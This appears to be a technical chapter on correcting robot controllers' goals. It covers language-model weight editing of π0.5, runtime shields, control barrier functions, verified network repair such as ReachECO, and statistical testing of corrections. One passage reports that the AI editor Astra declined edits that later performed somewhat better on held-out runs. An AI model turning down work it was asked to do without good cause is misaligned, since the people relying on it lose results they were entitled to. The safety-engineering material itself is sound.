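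A successful edit also turned out to be weak evidence of where a network stores something. Wang and Veitch (*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, 2025) used probes to pick 16 attention heads, out of a language model's 1,024, that seemed to encode truthfulness. The best edit they could find for those heads made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning did, but edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well. When they tried editing 24 heads one at a time, five were sufficient on their own, and none of the five had scored well with the probes.

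More recent causal tracing results vary with the wording and the model. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing put the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the sentence. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that generate text by filling in masked words. Tracing matched the best layers for editing almost perfectly in one, LLaDA (a correlation of 0.98), but poorly in another, Dream (0.33). The researchers therefore chose layers by trying edits and measuring the results. An engineer correcting a robot would be wise to do the same, though a successful edit wouldn't prove that she had found where the network stores its goal.

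### Language models as editors

In 2026 Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced weight-space programming in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. In this method, a general-purpose language model reads and rewrites another network's weights without gradient descent. The editing model fixed a failing control network by changing 3.5 per cent of its weights. It also changed 0.016 per cent of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, which raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

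The edit let Qwen use mathematical ability it already had, rather than teaching it new mathematics. According to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), the model had been repeating itself until it reached the length limit in 93 per cent of its answers, and the edit cut this to 33.1 per cent. The same approach brought no meaningful gain in Gemma 3 270M, which seldom repeated itself in this way and made ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra.

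### Sixty-five rows in π0.5

Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, tried this on robot controllers in simulation. The editor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could inspect the weights of a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO and do calculations in Python. In each session on π0.5's instructions, it could also make up to 50 requests for simulated runs or replays of recorded inputs, and one request could include many runs. It could not train the controller or see the instructions set aside for the final test.

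In practice runs on LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 had trouble with unfamiliar wording. Given the instruction "activate the cooking appliances heat source", it picked up a plate and ran out of time. It could turn on the stove when the instruction used the usual words, so the unfamiliar wording caused the failure.

Astra made its correction in the embedding table, the lookup table that turns each token of the instruction into a vector. The table has 257,152 rows of 2,048 numbers. For each row i that it chose to edit, Astra wrote

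E′ᵢ = (1 − αᵢ)Eᵢ + αᵢĒᵢ

Eᵢ is the old row, Ēᵢ is the row of a familiar word or the average of several such rows, and αᵢ sets how far the old row moves towards Ēᵢ. The row for "cooking" moved three quarters of the way to the row for "stove", and the row for "dairy" moved halfway to the average of "cheese", "milk" and "butter". With α at 1, the row for "cooker" became an exact copy of the row for "stove". Astra left every token in LIBERO's standard instructions unchanged.

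Three separate sessions produced three edits, which Zhang and colleagues tested on the same 765 held-out paraphrases:

| Session | Rows edited | Success before | Success after | Failures repaired | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 86.3% | 89.4% | 32 | 8 |
| B | 20 | 86.3% | 88.0% | 18 | 5 |
| C | 65 | 86.3% | 92.0% | 48 | 4 |

Session C changed less than 0.004 per cent of the controller's numbers. Most of its gain came from the 174 instructions in the hardest group, which describe objects and actions instead of naming them. Success on these rose from 59.8 to 78.2 per cent.

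None of the three edits produced a significant gain in an earlier test on 200 held-out paraphrases. The later test used the same edits on the entire held-out set, so it deserves more weight, but it was run with only one random seed. In session B's practice checks with five seeds, the edit clearly helped with one seed and caused a net loss of two successes with another.

### Why other instructions keep their actions

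Zhang and colleagues write the controller as

a = F(V(o), E[I(c)], z)

V(o) is the information from the camera images, I(c) is the list of tokens in instruction c, and E[I(c)] is the set of corresponding rows of E. The variable z is the set of random numbers the action expert starts from, and F is the rest of the network, which the edit does not change. If c contains no edited token, the network reads the same rows as before the edit, so F receives the same inputs and produces the same action a.

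The argument holds whatever the words mean and however the later layers work. No argument this strong applies to ROME, because it changes a matrix that every token passes through. In the test of session C's edit, all 430 runs without an edited token had the same outcome as before. In the 335 runs with an edited token, the success rate rose from 74.3 to 87.5 per cent.

The guarantee covers only single computations on identical inputs. In closed-loop operation, a simulator can render the same scene slightly differently between runs, and the robot may then take another path. In one check, up to 16 colour values in the first image differed by one level. This variation may explain why edits A and B each appeared to repair the same run in a separate set of tests where no instruction contained an edited word.

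If a version of π0.5 generates a text subtask before it moves, an engineer would have to check the words in that subtask too. The argument also does not cover instructions that contain an edited word, and it cannot replace a formal repair that proves a safety condition.

### How much came from the word list

When Zhang and colleagues moved the same 65 rows by the same distances in random directions, success fell slightly, to 85.2 per cent. They tried only one set of random directions, but the result suggests that the gain did not come just from disturbing those rows. Tests of edit B with the command "activate the cooktop" support this. Changing only the directions of the edited vectors removed about 83 per cent of the difference between π0.5's movement and the one it makes when told to heat the stove, while changing only their lengths did not reduce the difference.

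They also replaced each of the 65 rows completely with its destination, which is the same as setting every α to 1. Success reached 90.5 per cent. In 20 runs only Astra's partial moves succeeded, and in 9 only full replacement did, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.061). Most of the improvement therefore came from the list of words and destinations.

When one row becomes an exact copy of another, the network receives the same input as if somebody had typed the other word. A short program that replaces "cooker" with "stove" before the instruction reaches the robot would have the same effect, and its owner could read and undo it more easily. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their edit with such a program, with a person's list of synonyms or with fine-tuning. Astra's main contribution was to find the troublesome words without being given a list.

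Experiments on language models support the same conclusion. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the technique "adds legibility, not accuracy". The edits also held across different wordings only when the editor, Astra, knew that those wordings would be scored. Astra's practice runs included paraphrases from the same benchmark, though it never saw the ones in the final test.

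### Thirteen other attempts

Astra had much less success with other faults. In 13 further sessions, six on π0.5 and seven on the world-action model FastWAM, it kept only one edit. With that edit, FastWAM's success rate rose from 48.0 to 48.7 per cent over 700 runs, which is well within chance.

The three π0.5 sessions most relevant to correcting goals used LIBERO-PRO, which changes familiar scenes and tasks. When the task was changed, π0.5 succeeded only 26.3 per cent of the time and often carried out the scene's original task instead. In two sessions, the edits were removed after testing. In the third, the edit scaled down five unusually large rows that encode positions in the image, but it showed no benefit in practice runs and was withdrawn. In held-out runs with changed tasks, π0.5 succeeded 85 times out of 300 with that edit and 79 without it, which was not a significant difference.

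The goal of another three sessions was to help π0.5 recover from mistakes such as an empty grasp. In most failed runs the gripper opened and closed at least six times, but those runs also lasted longer. In one session, the gripper opened and closed no more often per step in failed runs than in successful ones, so the high count isn't evidence that this behavior caused the failures. Another edit made the gripper reopen more often after an empty grasp, but successes fell from 213 to 208 out of 352.

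The benchmark's instructions can end in technical labels such as "view 0 0 100 2 354 initstate 0". With these labels, FastWAM succeeded in 48.6 per cent of 210 runs, against 70.0 per cent without them. In four FastWAM sessions, Astra tried to make the network ignore the labels but found no edit that reliably worked. Anyone who controls the instruction can delete the labels instead. Like Qwen's looping, this fault seems to block an existing skill, so knowing that a fault does this is not enough to predict whether a weight edit will succeed.

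Astra's refusals are sensible for an editor, but they don't show that the faults could not be repaired. Two of the edits it declined performed somewhat better overall than the original weights on held-out runs. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several language models on 42 weight-editing tasks and found that they could not yet tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

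It is also unclear how well such editors understand the weights they change. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that an editor may find a useful change by search, without understanding the weights. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) replaces the language model with a fixed procedure, and cites an audit in which language models relied largely on shallow cues to interpret small networks. Astra could learn from simulated runs, so its success with π0.5 does not show whether it understood the weights.

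### Compared with a programmed lookup table

A hand-programmed arm might use a dictionary to translate words into targets, with entries such as `"stove": STOVE`. If "cooker" is missing, a programmer adds `"cooker": STOVE`. Astra's edit similarly changed which words trigger a skill π0.5 already had. It did not add a skill or remove an unwanted aim.

For the kitchen arm, such an edit would help if the arm went to the sink when its owner said "sink" but not when she said "washbasin". It would not help if the arm took every cup to the stove whatever she said, because changing the vector for "sink" has no effect when the output of the later layers doesn't depend on the instruction.

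A programmer can write a rule that "grapes" means the wine bottle only after the word "fermented", but a row in an embedding table holds the same numbers in every sentence. Session C replaced the row for "grapes" with an exact copy of the row for "wine", because the test instructions described a wine bottle as a container of fermented grapes. After this edit, "put the grapes in the bowl" gives the robot the same input as "put the wine in the bowl", and no later layer can recover the difference. With α at 0.5 or 0.75, the row keeps some of its original meaning for later layers to use.

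The four successes lost in session C show that even plausible substitutions can do harm. The robot had previously succeeded when told to "position both italian espresso makers on the cooking surface", but it failed after Astra moved "position" towards "put" and "cooking" towards "stove", although both changes suit the sentence. Zhang and colleagues did not test which row caused the failure.

Session C also made "basin" an exact copy of "bowl", which suited its test scenes. In the owner's kitchen, "put the cup in the basin" would make the arm search for a bowl. The owner could find this fault by reading the list of 65 edits, but not by running tests in which "basin" always means a bowl.

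## Enforcing hard limits by repair and runtime shields

Retraining, steering and weight edits can make a wanted behaviour more likely, but they cannot guarantee that an unwanted one will never happen. The owner of the kitchen arm needs that guarantee for some corrections, such as never lowering a plastic cup onto a lit burner. An engineer can express such a correction as a set of forbidden states, where a state is a list of measurable quantities such as positions and speeds. She can then put a second program between the controller and the motors to block actions that lead to a forbidden state. Or she can repair the controller, which means changing it so that it avoids those states while altering the rest as little as possible.

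### Why a one-step check acts too late

Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 m/s, can brake at up to 5 m/s², and chooses an action every half second. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its maximum braking, so it needs 100/10 = 10 metres to stop. If it brakes fully when it is 12 metres from an obstacle, it stops 2 metres short. If it instead keeps its speed for one more step, it covers 5 metres and is then 7 metres from the obstacle, too close to avoid a crash.

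A program that checks only whether the next step ends in a collision would allow this. At 12 metres it predicts a distance of 7 metres, and at 7 it predicts 2, so it does nothing either time. At 2 metres it orders full braking, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 8.9 metres per second. The program should have checked whether the vehicle could still stop after the next step. If it waits another step at 12 metres, the vehicle can no longer stop in time, so the program must brake immediately.

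Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use the term "losing set" for the states from which a robot cannot stay safe indefinitely. The remaining states form a controlled invariant set, where the robot always has an action that keeps it in the set. For the vehicle, the stopping-distance formula gives the boundary between the two sets. For more complicated machines, finding the exact boundary can take too much computation, and for some general classes of system no algorithm can always find it.

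### Runtime shields

A runtime shield monitors the controller's actions and replaces unsafe ones as the controller issues them. Engineers can work out the safe actions in advance or have the shield calculate them while the robot runs. The shield leaves the controller's weights unchanged. It also enforces a prohibition without relying on the network to interpret the word "never" correctly, which matters because OpenVLA mostly did the tasks it was told not to do.

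*Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a shield for a small drone, added after tests showed the limits of a learned safety layer. The shield runs 100 times a second and has no learned parameters. Its inputs are a depth image, the drone's estimated position, speed and orientation, the next waypoint and the times of the controller's decisions. Since a drone can fly sideways into something its camera no longer shows, the shield stores obstacles within 10 metres for 15 seconds.

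Overriding a robot can also trap it. The guard in *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) protects a simulated robot that follows everyday-language directions through buildings. When a forward step looks dangerous, the guard turns the robot to the nearest clear heading, moves it one step and returns control to the navigation network, which then replans. To keep the robot from getting stuck, the guard caps its interventions, deliberately letting some flagged steps through. The paper therefore describes the guard as a heuristic with no formal guarantee against collisions.

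### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula h(x) that is positive or zero in the allowed states x and negative in the others. A shield based on one permits an action u only if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action and α is a positive number. Well inside the allowed set, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all, so a robot that starts in the allowed set stays there.

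The shield needs a model of the robot to calculate ḣ. Engineers often write the model as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the state changes without a command and g describes the effect of the command. The barrier condition is then linear in u, so a computer can quickly find the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed.

For the vehicle, let p be its distance from a fixed obstacle and h = p − v²/(2a), the distance it has to spare. If it brakes at rate b, h changes at the rate −v(1 − b/a), and the condition becomes

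b ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

With α at 1, the shield requires no braking at 20 metres, at least 4 m/s² at 12 metres and the full 5 m/s² at 10 metres. If the controller is already braking hard enough, the shield leaves its command unchanged.

The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. On a wet road where the brakes manage 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 12.5 metres to stop, so at 12 metres it can no longer stop in time, although the formula still shows 2 metres to spare. The guarantee also depends on continuous correction. With α at 4, the condition would allow braking at only 1 m/s² at 12 metres. After half a second of that, the vehicle would be 7.1 metres from the obstacle and need 9.0 to stop. A designer therefore has to choose α to suit the time between decisions.

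### Shields on vision-language-action models

*VLSA* (2025) adds a barrier layer called AEGIS to VLAs without retraining them. A barrier function needs exact positions and shapes, but a VLA receives camera images and an instruction that doesn't say which objects the arm could hit. AEGIS therefore has to infer the obstacles from the images and text before it can apply the barrier function.

AEGIS is meant to prevent collisions, but other barrier filters enforce rules that depend on what an object is. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites work by Brunke and colleagues that applies such rules without changing the underlying controller. One such rule could let the kitchen arm put saucepans, but not cups, on the stove.

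### When the controller keeps aiming for the forbidden state

A shield changes what the robot does without changing the controller's goal. This works well if the forbidden state is merely on the way to the goal, because the robot can go round it. If the forbidden state is the goal itself, the controller will keep proposing actions that lead to it. With a barrier around the stove, the cup arm would carry each cup to the edge of the barrier and stop there, perhaps indefinitely, so it would obey the rule but put no cups in the sink. If the shield lost track of the stove, the arm would start carrying cups to it again.

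*Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls the extreme case "shield collapse", in which repeated disagreement between the controller and the shield blocks the task. It proposes FailBank, which first lets the controller run without interference and records what the shield would have done in each situation, then trains the controller on those actions. On a harder task involving an onion, the controller trained with FailBank finished, while the shielded one got stuck. But as with unlearning, the cup arm would also need examples of deliveries to the sink.

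### Repairing a prosthesis controller

Repair puts the limit into the controller itself. An engineer might look for the smallest change to the weights that removes a violation, but Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, warn that a small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour elsewhere. Suppose an artificial ankle's commanded angle is

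y = 0.5a + 2b

where a and b are sensor readings, and y must not exceed 10 degrees. When a is 20 and b is 1, y is 12. Lowering the first weight to 0.4 brings y down to 10. However, it also changes the command at a = −20 and b = 0, an ordinary moment in a step, from −10 to −8. Lowering the second weight from 2 to 0 fixes the violation too and keeps the ordinary command at −10, although it is a much larger change to the weights.

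Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, therefore include the original training data in the calculation. Their method, NNRepLayer, chooses new weights for one layer by solving

minimise Σ‖yₙ − tₙ‖² + δ, subject to Ψ(yₙ, xₙ) for every sample that must obey the limit

Here xₙ is a recorded input, yₙ the repaired network's output, tₙ the original target and Ψ the safety limit. No weight in the layer may change by more than δ, so the second term discourages large changes. The safety limit is a hard condition, so the program must satisfy it even if that reduces accuracy.

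The network's units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Solving the problem means finding the weights and, for each sample, which units are on. This makes it a mixed-integer quadratic program, and specialised software can search for the best solution. Changing several layers at once would multiply unknown weights by one another and make the problem much harder.

The group tried this on a powered lower-leg prosthesis. They recorded a healthy person walking and trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units to predict the ankle angle from the angles and speeds of the upper and lower leg. A conventional feedback rule then moved the ankle to the predicted angle. They tested three kinds of limit: a fixed range for the angle, a limit on how fast the angle may change, and a rule that the ankle must avoid certain angles when the thigh is in a certain position. A doctor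 might ask for the last kind to protect a patient's joints.

For each limit, the table gives the percentage of faulty test samples that each method fixed and, in brackets, the percentage of safe samples that it made faulty:

| Limit | NNRepLayer | Fine-tuning | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range | 99 (0.09) | 97 (0.95) | 98 (0.65) |
| Rate of change | 98 (0.19) | 88 (2.47) | 98 (0.28) |
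| Conditional rule | 93 (0.11) | 72 (0.27) | 76 (0.12) |

Repair does clearly better than retraining on the conditional rule. Retraining does about as well on the other two rules, but people had to label the faulty samples with acceptable angles for retraining. Majd's group then used an adapter to fit the prosthesis to the same healthy person. During ten-minute walks, the repaired networks kept the angle between −14 and 24 degrees and its rate of change within the limit.

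The mathematical guarantee covers only the samples used in the repair, which is why the test results are below 100 per cent. A companion paper, *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023), adds a verifier, a program that checks whole regions of inputs. The verifier looks for inputs that still break the limit, NNRepLayer repairs the network for those inputs, and the cycle repeats. If the cycle ends, the guarantee extends to the whole region, but nothing ensures that it will end. In one test, three rounds made every checked sample safe, along with all inputs within a set distance of it.

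Repair is slow for large networks, taking up to ten hours with 256 units per layer. It can also be impossible in the chosen layer, as it was for the last layer with both the rate limit and the conditional rule. All three limits apply only to the network's immediate output. That is enough for limiting the ankle angle, but a check on the vehicle's current command would not account for its stopping distance.

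### A network made of separate pieces

Changing a weight in an ordinary network affects its behaviour in nearly every state. *Safe-by-Repair* (Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2021) largely avoids this by using a two-level lattice network, which stores a list of linear controllers and picks one in each state. It groups the controllers, takes the lowest output in each group, and uses the highest of those.

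Suppose one group contains controllers that output 2 and 5, and another contains a single controller that outputs 1. The network outputs 2. If safety requires an output of at most 0, an engineer could change the controller that outputs 2 to output 0 instead. But the second group's result is still 1, so the network would now output 1, and she would have to lower that controller too.

The repair method solves two problems in turn. It first changes the active controller so that the known faulty state leads to a safe one, while limiting how far the robot can move from states already verified as safe, so that those states stay safe. It then adjusts the other controllers just enough for the network to select the repaired one. Both problems are convex, meaning that any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best one, so the software can solve them quickly.

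The test used a simulated car that must not cross a line at y = 3 metres. Santa Cruz and colleagues corrupted 25 of 1,850 training examples so that the car would steer over the line. They then repaired the controller at a faulty state in under nine seconds of computing time. In that state the car was at y = 2.999, one millimetre from the line, and the repaired controller turned it away in time. But it did so by ordering a turn of almost 10 radians per second, or about one and a half full rotations a second, which the simulation allows because it sets no limit on the turning rate. A real car in that position would probably already be in the losing set, and the repair would have to change an earlier action.

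### How ReachECO searches backwards

ReachECO, the method of Kresse and colleagues, is designed to find that earlier action. It works with controllers that divide the state space into a grid of box-shaped cells and give the same action everywhere within a cell, much as a decision tree does. The researchers use a kind of network that people can train by gradient descent and then convert exactly into a digital circuit of small lookup tables. The procedure has six steps:

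1. **Forward reachability.** Start with boxes that contain every permitted starting state. For each box, calculate a larger box that is certain to contain every state the robot could reach by its next decision, and check the states in between as well. Split the result along the borders of the cells and repeat.
2. **Failed regions.** Mark each box from which the controller's action could lead to a forbidden state or to a state already known to be losing.
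3. **Backward search.** Try other actions in the marked box. If none works, go back to the box before it and look for an action that keeps the robot safe for one step longer.
4. **Combination.** Find one action for each cell that satisfies all the repairs so far, staying close to the original controller where possible. If two repairs need different actions in the same cell, search further back.
5. **Local patch.** Add a correction to the controller's output in the changed cells only.
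6. **New check.** Resume forward reachability from the first step that the changes could affect.

In the braking example, a vehicle whose controller never brakes passes through distances of 12, 7 and 2 metres before it crashes. The forward calculation first detects a failure at 2 metres, where full braking cannot prevent a collision within one step. The search goes back to 7 metres and requires two safe steps, but full braking fails there too. At 12 metres, full braking gives three safe steps and then brings the vehicle to rest with 2 metres to spare. The patch therefore makes the controller brake in the cell for 12 metres at 10 metres per second, and in the cells the vehicle passes through as it slows down. ReachECO can also record the state at 7 metres as losing, so that later searches don't examine it again.

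The patch has the form

π′(x) = π₀(x) + Σ g_q(x)Δ_q

where π₀ is the original controller, Δ_q is the correction for cell q, and g_q(x) is 1 if the state x is in that cell and 0 otherwise. In every other cell, the sum is zero and the output is exactly the same as before. Kresse and colleagues compare the result to a shield built into the controller, with no safety calculation left to do while the robot runs.

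### What ReachECO guarantees

Kresse and colleagues prove that if ReachECO returns a repaired controller, the robot cannot enter a forbidden state from any of the starting states within the period checked. If the boxes at one step all lie within those of the step before, the guarantee holds indefinitely. They also prove that the procedure always finishes, returning either a repaired controller or "unknown".

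A repair may exist even when the result is "unknown". The boxes are larger than the sets of states they enclose, so they can overlap a forbidden region that the robot would never enter. If ReachECO tried every action, it would find a repair whenever one exists that its box calculations can confirm as safe, but Kresse's group calls such an exhaustive search "largely aspirational". As with barrier functions, all these guarantees assume that the equations describe the real robot correctly.

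The group tested ReachECO on three simulated tasks:

| Task | Forbidden | Unsafe runs before repair | Cells changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle (5 controllers) | Hitting it | 12.2 to 33.4% | 91 on average | About 2 seconds |
| Docking a spacecraft (3 controllers) | Flying too fast for the distance to the dock | 0, 0 and 24.1% | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 15, 23 and 65 minutes |
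| Driving round two obstacles (1 controller) | Touching one or turning too far | 0% of 1,000 | 39 | 42 seconds |

All nine controllers passed verification after repair. For the vehicle-task results in the table, the researchers gave ReachECO the exact losing set. Repair then changed the output in 8.2 per cent of states, while fine-tuning the same kind of network until it passed verification changed the output in 96.9 per cent. When they specified only that collisions were forbidden, repair took about 19 seconds and changed 153 cells on average. The simulated vehicles can brake at 100 m/s², roughly ten times what a real car can achieve, so the times and cell counts may not carry over to ordinary driving.

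In the obstacle task, the original controller had no accident in 1,000 test runs, but the forward calculation used for verification found a possible one after three steps. Few of the runs passed through some of the repaired cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the runs missed a rare accident or the boxes were too large and there was no danger, but the repair makes the controller certifiable in both cases.

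A patch that changes little of a controller's behaviour can still be large. In the docking controller that needed the most repair, ReachECO changed less than 0.001 per cent of the cells, but the patch nearly doubled the size of the circuit. The docking check followed the boxes for more than 850 steps, until all of them reached the dock, so it established both that the spacecraft arrives and that it obeys the speed limit.

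### Why it does not yet scale to a household robot

The vehicle task has two state variables, distance and relative speed, and the other two tasks have four each. A seven-jointed arm has at least fourteen, a position and a speed for every joint. Dividing each variable into ten intervals would produce a grid of 100 trillion cells. ReachECO examines only the cells that the robot can reach, but their number also grows quickly. A grid over raw camera images is infeasible, and the transformer inside a VLA does not divide its inputs into cells.

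Searching far back also takes a lot of computation. For the larger set of starting states in the vehicle task, ReachECO had to look at least 11 steps ahead. With 11 possible actions at each step, there are about 285 billion sequences. The researchers made the search manageable by giving ReachECO the losing set or by letting it try only full braking. Full braking is an obvious choice for a car, but the cup arm has no equally safe default because stopping abruptly may spill the coffee.

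### Describing the forbidden outcome

Shields and repair both need a formal description of what the robot must not do, written in quantities it can sense. A collision is a distance of zero, and an ankle limit is a range of angles. For the cup arm, the engineer might forbid every state in which the gripper is holding a cup, is horizontally within the stove's outline and is less than 10 centimetres above the burners. The vision system then has to locate the stove and identify whether the object in the gripper is a cup, so the rule depends on that system as much as an edited goal does.

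The formula may also differ from what the owner meant. If it applies to all objects instead of only cups, the arm can no longer put saucepans on the stove. If it covers only held objects, the arm may drop a cup onto the burner from 11 centimetres without violating it. Some requests are even harder to express as a formula. "Don't spill" requires an estimate of how full the cup is and how the liquid moves, and few robots can measure what an owner means by "don't make a mess".

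The docking result suggests that a proof could in principle cover the positive goal of getting every cup into the sink. The engineer would need to define "in the sink" in coordinates and supply equations for how a cup tips, slides and leaves the gripper.

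## Testing whether a correction worked

Formal proofs exist for few trained controllers, and they cover only the conditions that somebody wrote down. For most corrections the evidence has to come from trials. Suppose an engineer has retrained the kitchen arm to put cups in the sink. Before the owner relies on it, the engineer could test it as follows:

1. State the intended change. She writes down what should be different (a used cup ends up upright in the sink), what should stay the same (plates, saucepans, the grip) and what counts as a failure.
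2. Freeze the candidate. From here on, nobody adjusts the weights, the steering strength, the wording of the instruction or the camera settings.
3. Run the old and new versions from the same held-out starts. A start is one arrangement of objects, lighting and arm position, and "held-out" means that nobody used it while making the correction.
4. Count the repairs, where the old version failed and the new one succeeds, and the new failures, where the reverse happens.
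5. Test tasks that the correction was not meant to touch.
6. Test situations in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different places.

The second step matters because a test that guides further changes becomes part of the training. Suppose she runs twenty versions 200 times each, and all have a true success rate of 80 per cent. If the results vary independently, the best version will score about 85 per cent by luck alone. After using one set of starts to choose a version, she needs a fresh set to measure its success rate.

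For the last step, she has to guess what else the arm might have learned. In the owner's kitchen, the rules "the left end of the worktop", "the nearest steel container" and "beside the dirty plates" may all put cups in the sink. A kitchen with the sink on the right tests the first rule, a steel mixing bowl near the arm tests the second, and a stack of dirty plates on the table tests the third. Before testing each scene, she writes down where each rule would send the cup. Jiang's group did the same kind of test with groceries, changing the instruction but not the scene.

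### Why recorded inputs are not enough

A quicker check is to feed recorded camera images to the new version and compare its actions with the ones a person would choose. But in a recording, the next image is the same whatever the controller does.

A controller with smaller errors on recorded inputs can still end up further off course on the robot, because errors in the same direction add up. For example, two controllers might each have to move an arm in a straight line for 200 steps, where neither detects drift. The first errs by 1 millimetre to the left at every step, and the second errs by 2 millimetres, alternately to the left and right. The first controller's error is half as large on recorded inputs, but on the robot it ends 20 centimetres from the line, while the second ends on it.

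Recordings of the old version of the cup arm also stop at the stove, so they contain no images of the gripper above the sink, where the new version has to release the cup. A mismatch doesn't prove that something is wrong, because an arm can pass a plate on either side and still reach the sink. Recorded inputs are more useful for confirming that an edit didn't change other behavior, such as π0.5's response to instructions that contain none of the 65 edited tokens.

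### Counting repairs and new failures

Suppose the engineer runs both versions from 200 starts:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 145 | 5 |
| Old version fails | 20 | 30 |

The success rate rises from 75 to 82.5 per cent. A standard test that treats the results as two unrelated sets of 200 runs gives a p-value of about 0.07, which most researchers would not accept as evidence of a difference. That test ignores the pairing. In 175 starts both versions did equally well, so only the other 25 can show which is better. If the correction had no overall effect, each of those 25 would be as likely to be a new failure as a repair, like a coin toss. The exact paired test (McNemar's exact test) gives the probability that 25 tosses split at least as unevenly as 20 to 5:

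p = 2 × [C(25,0) + C(25,1) + … + C(25,5)] / 2²⁵ = 2 × 68,406 / 33,554,432 ≈ 0.004

Here C(25,k) is the number of ways to get exactly k new failures among the 25, and the factor of 2 allows for an uneven split in either direction.

The five new failures may be unacceptable even if the p-value is small. They are 3.3 per cent of the starts that used to succeed, and the true rate could be as high as about 7 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The engineer should watch all five. If the arm smashed the cup each time, the owner might prefer the old version, which didn't break her cups.

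Some of the 20 repairs may also be due to luck. A controller like π0.5 generates each movement from random numbers, so it can fail once and succeed the next time from the same start. Chance can also turn a success into a failure, and the test allows for both, but the engineer can't conclude that a particular start was repaired until she has repeated the trial. Running the old version twice from every start would show how many reversals to expect from chance alone.

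On tasks the correction should not have affected, it is easy to mistake a non-significant difference for evidence that the robot still performs as well. If the old version stacks 19 plates out of 20 and the new one 16, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.34. Twenty runs per task, the number Su's group used with PARTS, would often miss a loss of that size. It is better to decide in advance on the largest acceptable loss and do enough runs to rule out anything larger.

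### How much a clean record proves

If an arm fails with probability f, its chance of completing n independent runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 0.05:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 60 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate, f, is 4.9 per cent, so the arm could still fail as often as about once in twenty runs. To get f below 1 per cent, the engineer needs 299 clean runs, which take about 15 hours at three minutes each. If one run fails, she needs 473 runs in total. For larger numbers of clean runs, 3/n is a good approximation of f, where n is the number of runs.

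These figures hold only if the runs are independent and resemble the situations in which the arm will be used. Three hundred runs with one white cup in one kitchen are weak evidence of how the arm will handle a glass in a different kitchen.

Clean runs are also weak evidence about a rare fault. If the uncorrected arm put a cup on the stove once in a thousand runs on average, it would have a 74 per cent chance of completing 299 runs without doing so. The engineer should find situations in which the uncorrected version often fails and then test the corrected one there. A formal certificate can also cover states that random runs seldom reach.

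### Stopping a costly test early

Somebody has to reset the scene after every run on a real robot, so engineers want to stop testing as soon as the answer is clear. But if they check the results repeatedly and stop when p first falls below 0.05, they will accept too many corrections that don't work. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of a false positive rises from 5 to about 14 per cent.

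Sequential tests use stricter thresholds so that an engineer can check the results after every run. In a simple version for paired runs, she starts with a score of 1. She multiplies it by 1.5 for each repair, where only the new version succeeds, and by 0.5 for each new failure, where only the old version succeeds. Otherwise she leaves it unchanged. If the new version is no better than the old, repairs are no more likely than new failures, so the score doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, it then has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. She can therefore stop when it reaches 20 and accept that the new version is better.

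Eight repairs in a row bring the score to 25.6. If there were four repairs for every new failure, she could expect to stop after about 16 starts with differing results, since 13 repairs and 3 new failures give a score of 24.3. Being free to stop at any point makes the test less sensitive. With 12 repairs and 4 new failures the score is only 8.1, but a test planned from the outset for 16 such starts would have accepted the correction (one-sided p = 0.038).

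Snyder and colleagues' *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a sequential test for comparing two robot policies, designed to stop almost as early as possible. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to scores finer than success or failure, which can further reduce the number of runs, and *AnyRank* (2026) applies sequential testing to ranking policies. Finer scores can be misleading when the correction concerns a goal. If the arm gets half a point for gripping the cup and lifting it cleanly, a version that still goes to the stove can score well, so the engineer should record the destination separately.

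### What simulation can replace

A simulator can run both versions thousands of times overnight, starting them from exactly the same state with the same random numbers. It is also useful for testing dangerous scenes, such as a plastic cup near a lit burner, and for eliminating bad candidates before anyone runs them on a robot.

Simulation is less reliable for contact and handling. In the grocery experiments, π0.5 went for the original object about as often in simulation as on the real arm, but when it went for the requested one, it finished the task much less often on the real arm. The scenes differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that simulation can expose a wrong goal even when it overestimates the robot's skill.

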